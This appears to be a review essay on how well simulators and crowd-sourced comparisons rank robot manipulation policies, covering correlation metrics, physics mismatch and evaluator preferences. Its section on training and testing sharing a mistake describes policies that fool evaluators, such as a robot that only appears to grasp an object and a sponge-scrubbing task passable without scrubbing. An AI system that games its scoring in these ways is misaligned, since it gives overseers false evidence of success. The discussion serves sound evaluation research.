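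They built copies of six real scenes and ran each policy 20 times in reality and 50 times in simulation. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. The simulation scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with average progress scores from RoboArena. LIBERO, a popular hand-designed benchmark, couldn't separate the same policies because nearly all of them succeeded 90% to 95% of the time there, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

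However, PolaRiS tests a modified version of the policy that would run on the real robot. Jain and colleagues first train every policy briefly on a mixture that includes 10% simulated demonstrations, from scenes other than the test scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies, but too much of this training also made the ranking worse. The main obstacle seems to be the simulated images, since performance fell by about 25% when a policy received them while moving a real arm.

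Results from 2026 are mixed. *RoboLab* (2026) ranks four policies in the same order as RoboArena, which a random ranking would do once in 24 times, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.68. *MESA* (2026) broadly agrees with RoboArena but swaps two policies in the middle of the ranking. *MESA* compares versions of the policies that had trained on its own simulated data, because policies trained only on real data succeeded too rarely in its scenes to rank.

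*RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that generates video of what would follow each of the robot's actions, and GPT-4o scores the result. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched RoboArena's after the equivalent of 100 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, and the match improved with more trials.

*AnyRank* reports less encouraging results. With 50 real runs per policy and task, the correlations between simulated and real success on six tasks were 0.997, 0.84, 0.65, 0.42, 0.41 and −0.55. It also tested a video network on seven RoboArena policies. The overall correlation was high, but mainly because one policy was much worse than the others, and the network ranked the other six poorly. Such a correlation isn't much use to developers, who mostly need to choose between policies of similar quality.

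*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found a similar limit for SIMPLER with five policies. Kendall's tau between the SIMPLER ranking and published real results was 0.60, so eight of the ten pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The MMRV was only 0.064, so the misordered pairs were mostly policies with similar real success.

All these figures are uncertain because they are based on small numbers of policies. *H2RBench* (2026) has four methods per task, so it calculates its correlations over all 16 combinations of method and task. This gives steadier numbers, but differences in difficulty between tasks can inflate them. If one task is easy and another hard in both simulation and the real world, the correlation will be high even if the simulator doesn't rank the methods correctly on either task.

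### Whose taste decides

In 11% of RoboArena's comparisons, the preference didn't follow from the progress scores, usually because evaluators cared about something the scores left out. One evaluator preferred a robot that put an object on the table next to its bowl because this was "the more natural thing to do". Others favoured quick, decisive movements, though some users might prefer slower ones.

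Blind testing at many sites keeps one evaluator from favouring a particular laboratory, but it doesn't remove tastes that most evaluators share. Atreya and colleagues recommend publishing rankings by progress as well as by preference. Jangir and colleagues point out that their judges are ordinary people, the intended users of robots, rather than robotics researchers. This makes the sample more relevant, but people paid to watch short videos may care about different things than people who live with a robot.

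Comparisons also determine only the differences between the policies' Bradley-Terry scores, so the top policy could still fail most of its tasks. RoboArena's progress scores show whether any of the policies is good enough.

### The right order with the wrong physics

Suppose three policies place the cup successfully in 90%, 70% and 50% of simulated runs, but in only 60%, 40% and 20% of real ones. The simulated gripper has too much friction, so the simulator misses the slips that make three in ten real runs fail. The correlation is still 1 and the MMRV is still 0, which are perfect scores.

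SIMPLER's tests suggest that this can happen. Li and colleagues varied the can's mass, the gripper's friction and the friction of drawer joints within plausible limits. Success rates changed by up to 15%, but the ranking measures stayed good. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to compare policies, but it also means that good ranking measures are weak evidence that the friction is right.

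Jain and colleagues found no loss of performance when a real arm followed simulated joint movements while the policy saw real images. The objects were real too, so this tested the arm's simulated movement but not simulated contact between gripper and object. *RoboColiseum* (2026) compares real and simulated scores for 22 combinations of robot and task. It acknowledges that a controller can hide errors in the simulated mechanics by constantly correcting the arm's position, and that the platform doesn't feed contact forces back to its robot model.

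The simulators' developers mostly accept the objection. Li and colleagues limit SIMPLER largely to rigid objects and describe it as a guide for development, not a replacement for real tests. Jain and colleagues describe PolaRiS the same way and name soft objects and complex contact as weak points. Jangir and colleagues give the example of plugging in a charger, which is still hard to reproduce in current simulators. *AutoEval* (2025) avoids simulated physics by automating tests on real robot arms, though Jangir and colleagues note that it covers only five tasks in three fixed scenes.

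### When training and testing share a mistake

The policies in RoboArena and RobotArena ∞ learned mainly from demonstrations, so the rankings provide a fairly independent check on them. The check would be less independent if a developer trained a policy on a reward learned from similar comparisons of videos. A robot like OpenAI's, which only appeared to grasp its object, would then fool both the labellers of the training clips and the judges of the finished policy if they saw it from the same angle.

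RoboArena is partly protected against this because its evaluators set up the scene themselves and can inspect the object afterwards. In RobotArena ∞, Gemini receives the objects' positions and contacts as well as the images, so it could detect a gap between hand and object that viewers can't see. It can still reward luck, as when Octo got a high score in some scenes by slowly lowering its arm onto a workbench where the target happened to be.

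A shared scoring rule can cause the same problem without any preferences. One PolaRiS task asks the robot to scrub a frying pan with a sponge, but the score counts only reaching for the sponge, lifting it and moving it into the pan. People scored the real runs by the same rule. A policy that drops the sponge in the pan and stops would get full marks both in simulation and in the real world, and the correlation between the two sets of scores would look excellent even though the pan was never scrubbed.

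Atreya and colleagues recognise that any ranking can become less reliable once developers train their policies to do well on it, and that this has already affected crowd-sourced evaluations elsewhere. They think this problem is less likely in robotics while robots still fail so often, but want later studies to check whether the rankings continue to match people's experience of the robots. A measurement not used in training would help with that check; for the cup task, someone could weigh the coffee left in the cup.
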